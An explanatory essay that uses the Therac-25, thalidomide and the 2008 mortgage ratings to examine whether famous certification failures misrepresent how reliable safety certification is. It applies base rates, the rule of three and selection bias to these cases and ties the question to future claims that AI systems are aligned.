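# Do famous certification failures misrepresent how reliable safety certification is?

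## What does it mean to say that a safety certification failed?

In safety certification, a regulator, or an assessor that others trust, examines a product and formally judges it safe enough to use. Aviation authorities certify airliner designs before airlines may carry passengers in them. Drug agencies approve medicines before companies may sell them, and rating agencies grade bonds for investors who have no time to study every borrower. Most people who rely on these judgements could not check them. How far to trust such judgements is now also a question for artificial intelligence (AI), because a developer or an outside assessor may one day declare that a powerful AI system is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the aims its makers intend, and ask everyone else to act on that judgement.

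People who doubt official assurances usually point to disasters such as the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, the sedative thalidomide, the highly rated mortgage securities of 2008 and, more recently, the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Writers on AI often cite these cases. World Health Expo's *The deadly case of the Therac-25* presents that machine as a warning for medical AI, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) discusses the credit rating agencies alongside the 737 MAX, and *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI systems, opens with the two crashes. Others reply that such a list leaves out everything that certifiers correctly declared safe. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), for example, credits the auditing traditions of aerospace and medicine with having "dramatically improved safety",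 and cites a now old worldwide figure of one commercial airline accident per two million flights.

The two sides can agree on every fact about a crash and still disagree about certification, partly because "the certification failed" can mean several things.

### What a certifier asserts

An aircraft type certificate covers a design rather than an individual plane. Under US federal regulations (eCFR), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must find that the design meets the airworthiness requirements, or makes up for any shortfall with something equally safe. It must also find that "no feature or characteristic makes it unsafe for the category" the maker applied for.

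The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide for manufacturers, sorts failures by their effect on the aircraft and sets how often each class may occur, with no limit on failures that don't affect safety. A catastrophic failure, one that would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable", which the FAA takes to mean a probability of around one in a billion per flight hour, or less. No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. The FAA describes these numbers as guidelines for acceptable risk.

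The one-in-a-billion figure comes from rough estimates. In the 1960s, the British authority certifying Concorde estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that a tenth of them resulted from the design of aircraft systems. It therefore wanted such faults to cause less than one severe accident per ten million hours. Checking that total for a whole aircraft proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the limit, 10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

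If a fleet flies 50 million hours in its lifetime and one type of catastrophic failure occurs exactly at the limit of once per billion flight hours, the fleet should expect 0.05 such failures. The FAA can therefore reasonably describe that failure as one not anticipated on any aircraft of the type. But if a hundred different types of catastrophic failure each occurred at the limit, the fleet should expect five catastrophes, so a design could meet the limit and still crash. Designs can do much better than the limit, and the FAA notes that the values are not its goals for accident rates. The FAA's finding also assumes that the manufacturer builds the aircraft to the approved design and that airlines fly and maintain it by the approved procedures.

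Drug approval uses a different idea of safety, because all drugs can do harm. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), a company demonstrates safety by showing that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks under the conditions of use on the label. The agency accepts more risk when no other treatment exists, and less for a preventive medicine that healthy people will take. The same rate of liver damage could therefore be acceptable in a cancer drug and disqualifying in a hay fever tablet, and neither decision would be a mistake. The agency also acknowledges that some uncertainty at approval is inevitable, for example about how often rare serious side effects occur.

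A credit rating differs from the other cases because the agency gives a grade instead of a yes or no. S&P Global Ratings' *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* (2024) describes ratings as opinions about relative risk. A bond rated AA is, in the agency's opinion, less likely to default than one rated BBB, but the agency guarantees neither. Treating a rating as a certificate requires a cutoff, usually "investment grade" (BBB- or better), which regulators and investors have historically treated as suitable for financial institutions. S&P Global Ratings (2009) reported that from 1981 to 2008 an average of 0.28% of companies rated BBB defaulted within a year, compared with 7.28% of those rated B and none of those rated AAA.

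Each of these certifiers accepts some harm in advance, so an injury, a crash or a default after certification does not by itself show that the certifier was wrong. A "false assurance" is a certificate given to a product that is unsafe by the certifier's own standard. A drug's approval does not become a false assurance when a patient has a side effect that was known, labelled and tolerated. But if the maker of an aircraft underestimated a hazard, the aircraft's certificate is a false assurance from the day it is issued, even if the aircraft never crashes.

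This definition is somewhat generous to certifiers, because if the standard is too lax, a dangerous product can meet it and the certificate will still count as sound. No neutral definition can avoid this, since somebody has to decide what counts as safe enough. The best one can do is notice when a dispute is about the standard rather than about whether the certifier applied it properly.

### Three measures that people confuse

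Once false assurance has a definition, one can ask how common it is, and three quite different numbers can pass for the answer.

The false assurance rate is the share of certified products that are unsafe, or P(unsafe | certified), where the bar means "given that". It matters to someone boarding a plane or taking a pill. The false pass rate is the share of unsafe products that the certifier lets through, or P(certified | unsafe), and it measures how well the certifier catches them. The harm rate is harm per unit of use, such as fatal accidents per million flights.

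Suppose 1,000 products come up for certification and 100 are unsafe. The certifier passes 880 of the safe products and 20 of the unsafe ones.

| | Certified | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 880 | 20 | 900 |
| Unsafe | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The false assurance rate is 20/900, about 2.2%. The false pass rate is 20/100, or 20%. A defender of this certifier can truthfully announce that almost 98% of its certificates were sound, and a critic can announce, just as truthfully, that one unsafe product in five got past it. Neither has misread the table; they divided the same 20 products by different totals. The certifier has also done buyers some good: a product picked at random from the original pool had a 10% chance of being unsafe, and a certified one has a 2.2% chance. (It also turned away 20 safe products, a cost that neither the critic nor the defender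 is likely to bring up.)

The measures can differ much more than this. A second certifier might sign every application unread in a trade where only 10 in 1,000 candidates are unsafe. Its false assurance rate would be 1%, lower than that of the first certifier, which did the work, but its false pass rate would be 100% because all 10 unsafe candidates would be certified.

The table can't give a harm rate because it doesn't show how much people use the products or how dangerous the unsafe ones are. Suppose people use each certified product a million times a year, and a safe product injures someone once in ten million uses and an unsafe one once in a hundred thousand. The 880 safe products then cause 88 injuries a year and the 20 unsafe ones cause 200, which makes 288 injuries in 900 million uses, or 0.32 per million. If people used each unsafe product ten times as much, those products would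 cause 2,000 injuries a year and the harm rate would rise to about 1.9 per million, six times what it was, although the certifier had made exactly the same decisions. If the unsafe products had sold badly, the harm rate would have been lower and made the certifier look better.

Much of the evidence cited on both sides fits only one of these measures, or none. One accident per two million flights is a harm rate, and it doesn't show how many certified designs contain a fault that should have prevented certification. On the critical side, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that Boeing itself had come to certify 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX, under authority delegated by the FAA. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* cites an analysis of FAA audits from 2005 to 2008 that found 45 instances in which the agency had missed failures in the certification of safety systems. Both facts are good reasons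 to worry about how the FAA worked, but neither gives a rate of false assurance, because the 45 instances are a count without a total and a lapse in procedure does not necessarily make an aircraft unsafe.

The false pass rate is the hardest of the three to measure. A certifier can't fill in a table like the one above, because the products it refuses mostly stay off the market and nobody finds out which of them would have hurt people. The false assurance rate is easier to measure, since researchers can follow certified products and count those that later prove unsafe. That count tends to be too low, because some faults never surface and recently certified products have had little time to fail.

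The same confusion can arise with credit ratings. S&P judges its ratings mainly by whether companies with higher grades default less often than those with lower ones. In 1991, 0.74% of companies rated BBB defaulted, as did 16.25% of those rated B and 33.87% of those in the lowest group, CCC and below. In 2006 the figures were zero, 0.78% and 13.08%. The order held in both years, so the ratings succeeded by S&P's main measure. But the default rate for B-rated companies was about twenty times as high in 1991 as in 2006, so an investor who read "B" as a fixed chance of default would have been wrong.

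### Base rates and the rule of three

A base rate is how often something happens in a class of cases, called the reference class. If 3 of every 100 drugs approved in some period later proved unsafe, the base rate for drugs from that period would be 3%. Someone who knew nothing else about a newly approved drug could start by estimating a 3% chance that it will prove unsafe.

Every product belongs to many classes. A new cancer drug is an approved drug, an approved cancer drug, and perhaps one that the FDA approved early, on partial evidence, and the base rate may differ for each. A narrow class resembles the case at hand more closely but contains fewer examples, so its rate fluctuates more. In an extreme case from S&P's record of structured finance, meaning securities built from pools of loans, the one-year default rate for BBB- securities was 57.14% (four in seven) in 1988 and zero in each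 of the next two years. S&P warns that small samples distort such comparisons. No rule settles which class is the right one, so one can only give reasons for a choice and check whether the answer holds under a different choice.

Sometimes the class contains no failures at all. That does not make the failure rate zero, and a piece of arithmetic known as the rule of three puts a ceiling on it. Suppose that each of n independent trials has the same probability p of failure. The chance of getting through all n without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Now look for the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

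(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n.

After n trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is approximately 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. The approximation is good even for modest n. For n = 30 it gives 10%, and the exact bound is 9.5%.

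If 3,000 patients take a new drug in a trial and none suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. At that rate, about 1,000 people would suffer liver failure if a million took the drug. The Institute of Medicine's *Ethical and Scientific Issues in Studying the Safety of Approved Drugs* (2012) reports that when the FDA approves a drug, it knows far less about the drug's risks than about its efficacy, and that some harms may be too rare to have shown up.

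By the same rule, an aircraft manufacturer would need three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure to show by testing alone that such a failure happens no more than once in a billion hours. That is about 340,000 years for a single aircraft flying day and night. Nobody can run that test, so the FAA relies instead on engineering analysis, past service experience and a requirement that no single fault be able to bring the aircraft down. It warns that a calculated probability is generally insufficient without them. Confidence in a type certificate therefore comes mostly from reasoning about the design and only a little from counting safe flights.

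The rule of three also applies to certificates. If 60 products of one kind had received certificates and none had turned out unsafe, the false assurance rate for that kind could still be as high as 5%. This bound holds only if the trials are independent and the failures are visible. S&P saw no AAA-rated company default within a year in any of the 28 years to 2008. But a recession strains many companies at once, so a thousand company-years in that record provide much less evidence than a thousand independent trials, and a bound of 3/1,000 would be too low.

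## What kind of failures were Therac-25, thalidomide and the 2008 ratings?

In all three cases, someone vouched for a product that later did great harm. Whether each case counts against safety certification depends on who vouched for the product, what they had checked, and how many similar products they had passed.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a linear accelerator that treated tumours with beams of electrons or X-rays. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, installed eleven, five in the United States and six in Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines massively overdosed at least six patients, three of whom died of complications from the overdose. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) is the fullest account and draws on lawsuits and the files of US and Canadian agencies. Leveson points out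 in *Medical Devices* that nobody ever officially investigated the accidents, so the 1993 paper gives only a partial account of AECL's software development.

The FDA required only a "pre-market notification" for the Therac-25, not the kind of approval it requires for a drug. The company had to establish that its machine was substantially equivalent, in safety and effectiveness, to a product already on the market. That is a much weaker claim than that somebody had examined the machine and found it safe, and its value depends on how sound the comparison is.

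The good safety record of earlier medical accelerators was a poor guide to the Therac-25 because those machines protected patients in a different way. AECL's Therac-6 and Therac-20 were older accelerators with a computer added for convenience, and they kept the usual hardware interlocks, which physically stop the beam when something is out of place. AECL left many of these interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. One programmer had written that software over several years, with very little documentation, and had reused parts of it from the Therac-6. After the accidents, a medical physicist wrote that people in the field had let the "hitherto excellent record" of medical accelerators reassure them.

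AECL carried out a safety analysis in March 1983 using a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a hazard and works back through the faults that could produce it, with a probability for each. The analysis left out any remaining programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, and the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number, and both apparently covered only hardware faults. The numbers look as demanding as the FAA's one in a billion for airliners.

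The accidents in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986 show what the analysis had missed. The operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, then moved the cursor back up and corrected the letter, all within the eight seconds or so that the machine needed to set its magnets. During most of that time the program did not register the change. One part of the software moved the equipment into position for electrons while another left the beam at its X-ray setting, which uses about a hundred times as much current. The filter that normally weakens the X-ray beam was out of the way. The first patient should have received 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) and probably received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second. The radiation overloaded the machine's sensors, so the screen showed an underdose, and the operator pressed the key to proceed.

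The Therac-20 contained the same error. A physicist at the University of Chicago noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students started using the machine. He traced this to the students' odd ways of editing the settings. Nobody was hurt, because the machine's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

A certifier could therefore have rejected the design without finding the bug. An FDA official concluded in 1987 that the agency could not possibly find every way the software might fail, and testing would probably have missed an error that depended on a few seconds of fast typing. But the FAA's rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe would have disqualified the design however good the code was. Leveson and Turner call the absence of such protection a violation of basic engineering principles. They also quote a proposal, made after the accidents,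 that an independent panel should analyse each new type of accelerator before anyone uses it, which nobody had done for the Therac-25.

Much of the false assurance came later, from the manufacturer, AECL. When a physicist in Georgia asked in 1985 whether the machine could deliver an unspread electron beam, AECL's engineers told him it could not. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a switch, although it couldn't reproduce the fault, and told hospitals that its repair had improved safety by a factor of at least 100,000. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, then developed a strange burn, the hospital's staff ruled out an overdose partly because of that claim, their physicist later wrote. AECL also told the hospital that the machine could not have caused the damage and that there had apparently been no similar cases.

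Regulators' handling of the Therac-25 was mixed. In November 1985, Canada's radiation bureau asked AECL for changes that the machine needed to comply with Canadian law, but AECL had not made all of them when the Tyler accidents happened about five months later. The FDA audited the switch repair, which addressed the wrong fault, and users were then told they could return to normal operation. That audit is the closest the case comes to a regulator examining the machine and being misled.

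Therac-25's failure rate depends on whether you count designs, machines or patients. All eleven machines relied on the same software, so the one design that AECL submitted was unsafe, and the FDA declared it defective in 1986 and again in 1987. Four of the eleven machines are known to have overdosed someone. Failures per patient were rare. The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 people over two years before its first accident. By the rule of three, 500 patients without an accident are compatible with an accident rate as high as 0.6%, which no clinic would accept for an overdose of this size. The six known cases may also be an undercount, because hospitals had no duty to report accidents at the time. A government study found that the FDA knew of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

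### Thalidomide

Thalidomide was a sedative made by the West German company Chemie Grünenthal. It went on sale there without a prescription in 1957. West German law did not require the company to prove to a regulator that the drug was safe before selling it. The company itself promoted the drug as safe, even for pregnant women. Many of them took it for morning sickness, a use nobody had studied, according to Global Health NOW. Thousands of babies were born with severe defects.

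US law required evidence of safety before a drug could be sold. When the American company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960, the application went to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the FDA the month before. She later recalled that her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be an easy first assignment. According to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), Merrell also expected no trouble, since the drug was already widely used abroad.

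Kelsey thought the evidence was poor. The clinical reports were too few and relied largely on doctors' testimonials, according to Smithsonian Magazine, and in December 1960 a British medical journal published reports of painful nerve inflammation in people taking the drug. Neither she nor Merrell knew about the birth defects. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* explains that she would have had to prove the drug unsafe to reject it outright, and she had no data to do so. She could ask for better evidence, which reset the agency's 60-day deadline. An FDA historian told WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024) that this happened several times. About a year after the application, researchers in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to the defects, and Merrell withdrew it. The drug never went on sale in the United States, and FDA's *Frances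 Oldham Kelsey* credits the near miss with helping to pass the 1962 law that fundamentally changed American drug regulation.

The FDA's refusal to approve thalidomide is weaker evidence that certification is reliable than it seems. If the FDA didn't respond within 60 days, a drug could go on sale automatically, and Frances Kelsey, the reviewer, recalled that this had happened at least once. A busier or less stubborn reviewer might easily have let thalidomide through. Americans were protected partly by Kelsey herself and partly by the rule that the company had to produce the evidence, which meant she could be right to refuse the drug without knowing what was wrong with it.

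Thalidomide is also a rare case in which we know what a refused product would have done, because other countries sold the drug and the harm there showed that the FDA was right to refuse it. This gives us one confirmed case of a certifier refusing an unsafe product under a premarket safety rule. It does not give a rate, which would require knowing how many other dangerous drugs the FDA stopped in those years and how many it missed.

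Thalidomide was on sale in dozens of countries, but regulators had not necessarily examined it in all of them, so its sale in a country doesn't always mean that a certification failed there. In West Germany, the failure was that no such examination was required.

### The 2008 ratings

Professional assessors did examine the securities they rated before the 2008 crisis. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US government set up to explain the crisis, concluded that major firms and investors had "blindly relied" on credit rating agencies. The head of Citigroup told the commission that a multibillion-dollar position in highly rated mortgage securities would "not in any way have excited my attention".

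A mortgage security pays investors from the repayments on a pool of home loans. The bank that creates it usually divides it into slices, called tranches. The lowest tranche absorbs the first losses and the top tranche the last, so a pool of quite risky loans can still produce a top tranche that looks very safe. Between 2000 and 2007, the ratings agency Moody's gave its highest rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities. It later downgraded about 80% of those it had rated triple-A in 2006, according to the commission's staff.

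The record for companies is very different. From 1981 to 2008, no company rated AAA defaulted within a year, according to the S&P figures given earlier.

The 80% and zero figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts downgrades and the second counts defaults, and a security can slip from AAA to AA and still pay in full. Companies lose top ratings too. The figures also come from different agencies, and 2006 was one of the worst years for mortgage lending. Even so, a triple-A rating is supposed to survive hard times, and the agency downgraded four in five of these securities. That counts as false assurance under the definition used here, because the agency itself judged that the rating hadn't held. It is hard to think of any class of triple-A corporate bonds with a downgrade rate close to that.

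The same letters could mean such different things because mortgages can default together. Suppose 100 mortgages back a security whose top tranche loses money only if more than 20 of them default, and that a defaulted mortgage pays back nothing. If each mortgage independently has a 5% chance of default, the top tranche loses money about once in 50 million cases. Now add a one-in-fifty chance of a national slump in house prices, in which each mortgage has a 30% chance of default. In a slump, the chance that more than 20 default is about 98%, so the top tranche's overall chance of loss becomes about 2%. That is roughly a million times higher, although the average default rate rises only from 5% to 5.5%. The same slump would also cause losses in nearly every other top tranche built the same way.

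The rating agencies' models were less crude than this, but they faced the same difficulty. Years without a slump provide almost no information about the number that matters most, however many securities survive them. Banks made the problem worse by building new securities, called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), out of slices of the old ones. The assets in these CDOs looked separate but largely depended on house prices. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) found that, on average, 70% of the underlying securities in CDOs of this kind were backed by mortgages or home equity loans and another 19% were slices of other housing CDOs. About three quarters consisted of mortgages made in 2005 and 2006.

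The banks that created the securities also paid for the ratings. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee reported that the three largest agencies' combined annual revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complex instruments. Its investigators concluded that the two largest had let Wall Street influence their analysis for money. Froeba (2010), who had worked at Moody's, told the inquiry commission that analysts there used to fear getting a rating wrong but came to fear losing their jobs, after hearing of colleagues who were dismissed for describing risks accurately.

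Moody's account is more innocent. Weill (2010), who had led the team monitoring its mortgage ratings, said in *Testimony of Nicolas Weill* that in early 2007 the agency believed the securities had sufficient protection. He may well be right about what people believed, because if a company gets rid of the analysts who see a risk, those who remain can sincerely not see it. Froeba's account rests partly on what people at Moody's had heard, but some independent evidence supports the idea that money mattered. *Credit Rating Crisis* found that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded, as one would expect if banks shopped around for the most lenient agency, though such tranches may have differed in other ways.

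Payment by the issuer can't be the whole explanation for the failure of the 2008 ratings, because companies also pay for the ratings on their own bonds, and those ratings held up far better. The mortgage securities involved the same conflict of interest, but they were also a new kind of product, and the agencies had no record of how they behaved in a national housing slump.

### How far the cases belong together

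None of the three is a clear example of a strict, independent certifier studying a product thoroughly and wrongly passing it. No such certifier studied the Therac-25 thoroughly before it was sold. West Germany had no strict, independent certifier for thalidomide, and the American certifier, which had the power to refuse approval, withheld it. The rating agencies did analyze the products they rated, but the sellers paid them to do so.

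If every failure is reclassified afterwards as not real certification, then certification can never fail. Excluding these three cases is legitimate only if people could have distinguished them from real certification before the harm happened. I think they mostly could have. The law set out the equivalence route for medical devices, West German law required no premarket safety check for drugs, and people in finance knew who paid for ratings and how new the mortgage securities were. But the people relying on the assurances often did not make the distinction. A Therac-25 operator testified that her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible, and she had no reason to ask which procedure the FDA had used. For someone who sees only the stamp of approval, the three cases are fair evidence that it can mean very little.

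In all three cases, people also trusted a good record that belonged to something slightly different. The accelerators with the excellent record had hardware interlocks, which the Therac-25 lacked. The triple-A bonds that had never defaulted were corporate bonds, not mortgage securities. Merrell relied on thalidomide's wide use abroad, which could reveal common side effects in the adults who took it but could not show its effects in pregnancy until enough of the women who had taken it gave birth.

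## When does citing famous failures mislead?

The usual complaint about a list of disasters is that whoever drew it up picked the cases because they were disasters. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. People know about the Therac-25, thalidomide and the 2008 ratings because something went badly wrong.
2. A certificate that holds makes no news, so it has almost no chance of joining the list.
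3. The list would therefore look much the same whether certificates failed often or hardly ever.
4. So the list cannot tell anyone how often certificates fail.

A few famous failures don't show how often certification fails. Suppose two countries each issue 50,000 certificates. In one, a tenth of the certificates are false assurances, which makes 5,000 failures. In the other, one in 10,000 is a false assurance, which makes five. A critic in either country could cite four terrible failures, and a reader who saw only those examples couldn't tell which country the critic was describing.

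Famous failures do give some information about the failure rate, because a critic can cite only as many failures as have happened. Known failures also set a minimum for the rate. Four failures among 50,000 certificates mean a rate of at least 0.008%, which rules out very few possible rates. But in a trade with only 20 certified products, four known failures would mean that at least a fifth of the certificates were bad. So famous failures are more informative about a trade that certifies few products, provided that somebody has counted its certified products.

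### Why striking cases seem common

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they named the availability heuristic. It usually works because common things are easier to recall, but other things also affect ease of recall. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five letters (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, yet 105 people chose first place for most of the letters, probably because it is much easier to think of words that start with K than words with K as the third letter, like "ask". In a variant of the study, paying people for accurate answers made no difference.

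In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) paired 41 causes of death in 106 combinations and asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, which cause in each pair killed more Americans. People generally chose correctly when one cause killed at least twice as many as the other, but they made some large mistakes. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members picked strokes. The students rated tornadoes as deadlier than asthma, though asthma killed about 20 times as many people.

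Lichtenstein and colleagues partly blamed the news. In the local daily paper, they counted 278 reported deaths by homicide and 29 by suicide, although suicide killed more people. They also noted that newspapers don't report successful flights or the uneventful running of nuclear reactors. When they told 30 students how publicity and memorable details distort such judgements and asked them to resist these effects, the students did no better than those who had not been warned.

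Part of this famous result has not held up. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, re-analysed the original data alongside similar studies from Germany and Switzerland. In all three countries, the media gave dramatic deaths too much attention and undramatic ones too little. But people overestimated dramatic deaths only in the original American data, and the combined evidence from the three studies favoured no such effect. People's estimates tracked the deaths they could recall among people they knew. If people judge certificates in the same way, they may trust them too much, because most have taken pills and boarded planes for years without harm. That is a guess, since the studies concerned causes of death.

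Even a reader with perfect judgement couldn't tell from the disaster list alone how often certification fails, so the objection to the list doesn't depend on the psychology.

### Choosing cases by how they ended

Political scientists call the underlying mistake "selecting on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases by their outcome. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, shows how this can mislead. Scholars who wanted to explain rapid economic growth often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments tightly controlled workers and unions, and many scholars concluded that such control helped growth.

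Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on how much they repressed labour and compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Among East Asian countries alone, the scores accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. In the larger set of countries they accounted for 7%, and growth was slightly lower where repression was greater. Many slow-growing countries had also repressed their workers. She noted that such a simple test couldn't disprove the theory that repressing labour helps growth.

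The same objection applies to a trait shared by the Therac-25, thalidomide and the 2008 ratings, which is that people trusted the good record of something slightly different. That trust may have caused the failures, but makers of successful products rely on earlier models too. Unless they do so less often than makers of failed products, the shared trait does not help explain the failures.

Comparing a failure with a case that ended differently helps show what caused it. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, discusses why the bias should worry even researchers who don't want to generalise. The Therac-25 is a good example. Someone who studied only that machine might blame the Tyler accidents on the programming error alone. The same error did no harm in the Therac-20, which had interlocks that the Therac-25 lacked, so the injuries required both the error and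 the missing interlocks.

A study's end date can also determine what it finds. Geddes's example is Albert Hirschman's essay on inflation in Chile, which suggested that countries eventually learn to control inflation. His figures ended in 1961, after two unusually calm years, and figures for the next decade showed no sign of such learning. The end date matters for safety records too. A review of the Boeing 737 MAX in the summer of 2018 would have found no fatal crashes, but a review a year later would have found two.

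Geddes thought studies of striking cases were ideal for working out how things happen and for suggesting causes, which researchers must then test against other evidence. A single case can also show that something is possible. AECL told hospitals that its machine could not have overdosed a patient, and one overdose was enough to disprove this.

One or two failures can refute a claimed failure rate if it is extremely low. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) roughly estimates that hospitals gave 100,000 treatments with the Therac-25, assuming 20 machine-years of use at 250 days a year and 20 patients a day. AECL's safety analysis, which apparently covered only hardware faults, had put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹. If that was the probability per treatment, the expected number of such errors in 100,000 treatments was 0.0004, but the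 clinic in Tyler had two within a few weeks.

### The same mistake in reassuring lists

Optimists about AI also argue from past cases. Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, has answered fears about AI by recalling the myth of Prometheus. He says fire can burn down cities but also kept people warm and safe, and he suspects the benefits win out for "most – all?" new technologies. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, listed past alarms in a public debate: Socrates feared that writing would ruin people's memories, the Catholic Church opposed the printing press, and people thought passengers couldn't breathe on a train going 50 km/h. The implied argument is that people usually overestimate the risks of new technology, so they are probably overestimating the risks of AI.

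People kept using every technology on these lists. Where the warnings were right, as with passenger airships and certain pesticides and food additives, people mostly abandoned the technology, and nobody would now cite it as a false alarm. This is survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that passed some filter. The lists show that people overestimated the risks of technologies that turned out to be safe, which is true by definition. Putting AI on such a list assumes that it will turn out to be safe, which is the point in dispute.

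A better argument than a list of groundless fears is that most dangerous technologies may become safe through trial and error. Engines used to catch fire, for example, and engineers added firewalls and extinguishers until fires became rare. But this argument depends on people noticing each failure, surviving it and changing the design. Whether people could do this with AI is a separate dispute.

Some people make do with a list of one. People once worried about coffee, coffee is fine, and therefore AI will be fine. But everybody already knew that some fears had proved groundless, so a speaker who goes looking for one and finds it has told the audience nothing new. If somebody had drawn coffee at random from a complete list of past alarms, it would count for a little, like one ball drawn from an urn. To get a rule, one would have to compare the false alarms with the justified ones, and also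 with dangers that people ignored for too long, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. It's hard to see how anyone could compile that list fairly. (Coffee isn't even a clean example. Some rulers feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and they did play a part in the French one.)

People who worry about AI sometimes argue the same way. A favourite story is that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that a great expert can be wrong about what is impossible, but not how often experts make that mistake.

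Certified products go through a similar filter. If a regulator approves 100 drugs and later withdraws five, pharmacies will stock only drugs from the remaining 95. Anyone who judged the regulator by the drugs on the shelves would conclude that all its approvals were sound.

### Failures that nobody traces

A certificate can also look sound because nobody connected the harm with the product. *Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance* (2016) points out that the Therac-25's designers never heard about the Therac-20's faults. The older machine had not visibly failed, so they assumed its software had no faults. A blown fuse meant that the software had failed and the hardware had prevented harm, but in the record it looked like a success.

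Suppose that 40 of 1,000 certified products are unsafe and that investigators trace the harm from a quarter of them. The record will then contain 10 failures, implying a false assurance rate of 1% when the true rate is 4%. How many failures go unrecorded depends on the kind of harm. Thalidomide caused defects so unusual that doctors noticed them. A drug that slightly raised the number of heart attacks among elderly patients could kill more people before anyone suspected it, because elderly patients have heart attacks anyway. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulators to approve advanced AI systems in advance, notes that thalidomide caused 17 abnormal births even in the United States, where it never went on sale.

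The Therac-25's early clean record was weak evidence that the machine was safe. By the estimate above, hospitals had given about 50,000 treatments before the first known accident in June 1985. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a rate of up to 6 accidents per 100,000 treatments. The six known accidents in an estimated 100,000 treatments match that upper limit. The exact match is luck, because the number of treatments is a guess, but the clean record was never evidence against a rate that high. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* reaches a similar conclusion by counting the record as 50,000 operating hours. Under the engineering standard it uses, claiming even the lowest grade of reliability would take 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure.

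People also tend to treat what they have never seen as impossible. Yudkowsky's essay *Availability* gives the example of people who refuse flood insurance, even at heavily subsidised prices, when there has been no recent flood. He writes that dams and levees can make this worse, because they stop the small floods and people then take fewer precautions. The rare flood that gets through does so much damage that the yearly average goes up. This claim is surprising, and he cites only one book for it, from 1978. If it is right, certification could similarly leave users less prepared for a major failure by removing the minor ones that would have kept them wary.

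### What writers on AI claim when they cite the cases

Most of the works on AI named so far cite famous failures for purposes other than estimating how often certification fails. *Certified Safe* compares today's AI developers with the drug companies of the 1930s, which the law largely left to regulate themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that the United States began to require approval of new drugs after a medicine containing sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937, and tightened the rules again after thalidomide. Both works treat drug disasters as a reason for more certification, so a reader who takes thalidomide as proof that official approval is worthless reaches a conclusion that neither work does.

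*Frontier AI Auditing* does make a general claim, that many industries accepted rigorous outside checks only after serious incidents. Geddes's objection applies here in part, because industries that had a disaster and never reformed would be missing from the history. To its credit, the paper includes a case that doesn't fit this pattern. American aviation industry leaders pressed for the first federal safety law in 1926 because they thought aviation could not reach its commercial potential without one.

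*Software is infrastructure* (2025), a paper about ordinary software, shows how a case can support one claim better than another. It uses the Therac-25 accidents to explain how a program that runs several tasks at once can fail when the tasks happen in an unexpected order, and they illustrate this well. The paper also stresses that nobody had formally verified the code, meaning proved mathematically that it met its specification. The accidents are weaker evidence for that remedy, because hardly any software was formally verified in the 1980s, including software that never hurt a patient.

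The works that cite the 737 MAX come closer to giving a failure rate, but *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* reports 45 missed failures without a total to compare them with. World Health Expo cites the Therac-25 as a warning, which only requires showing that failure is possible.

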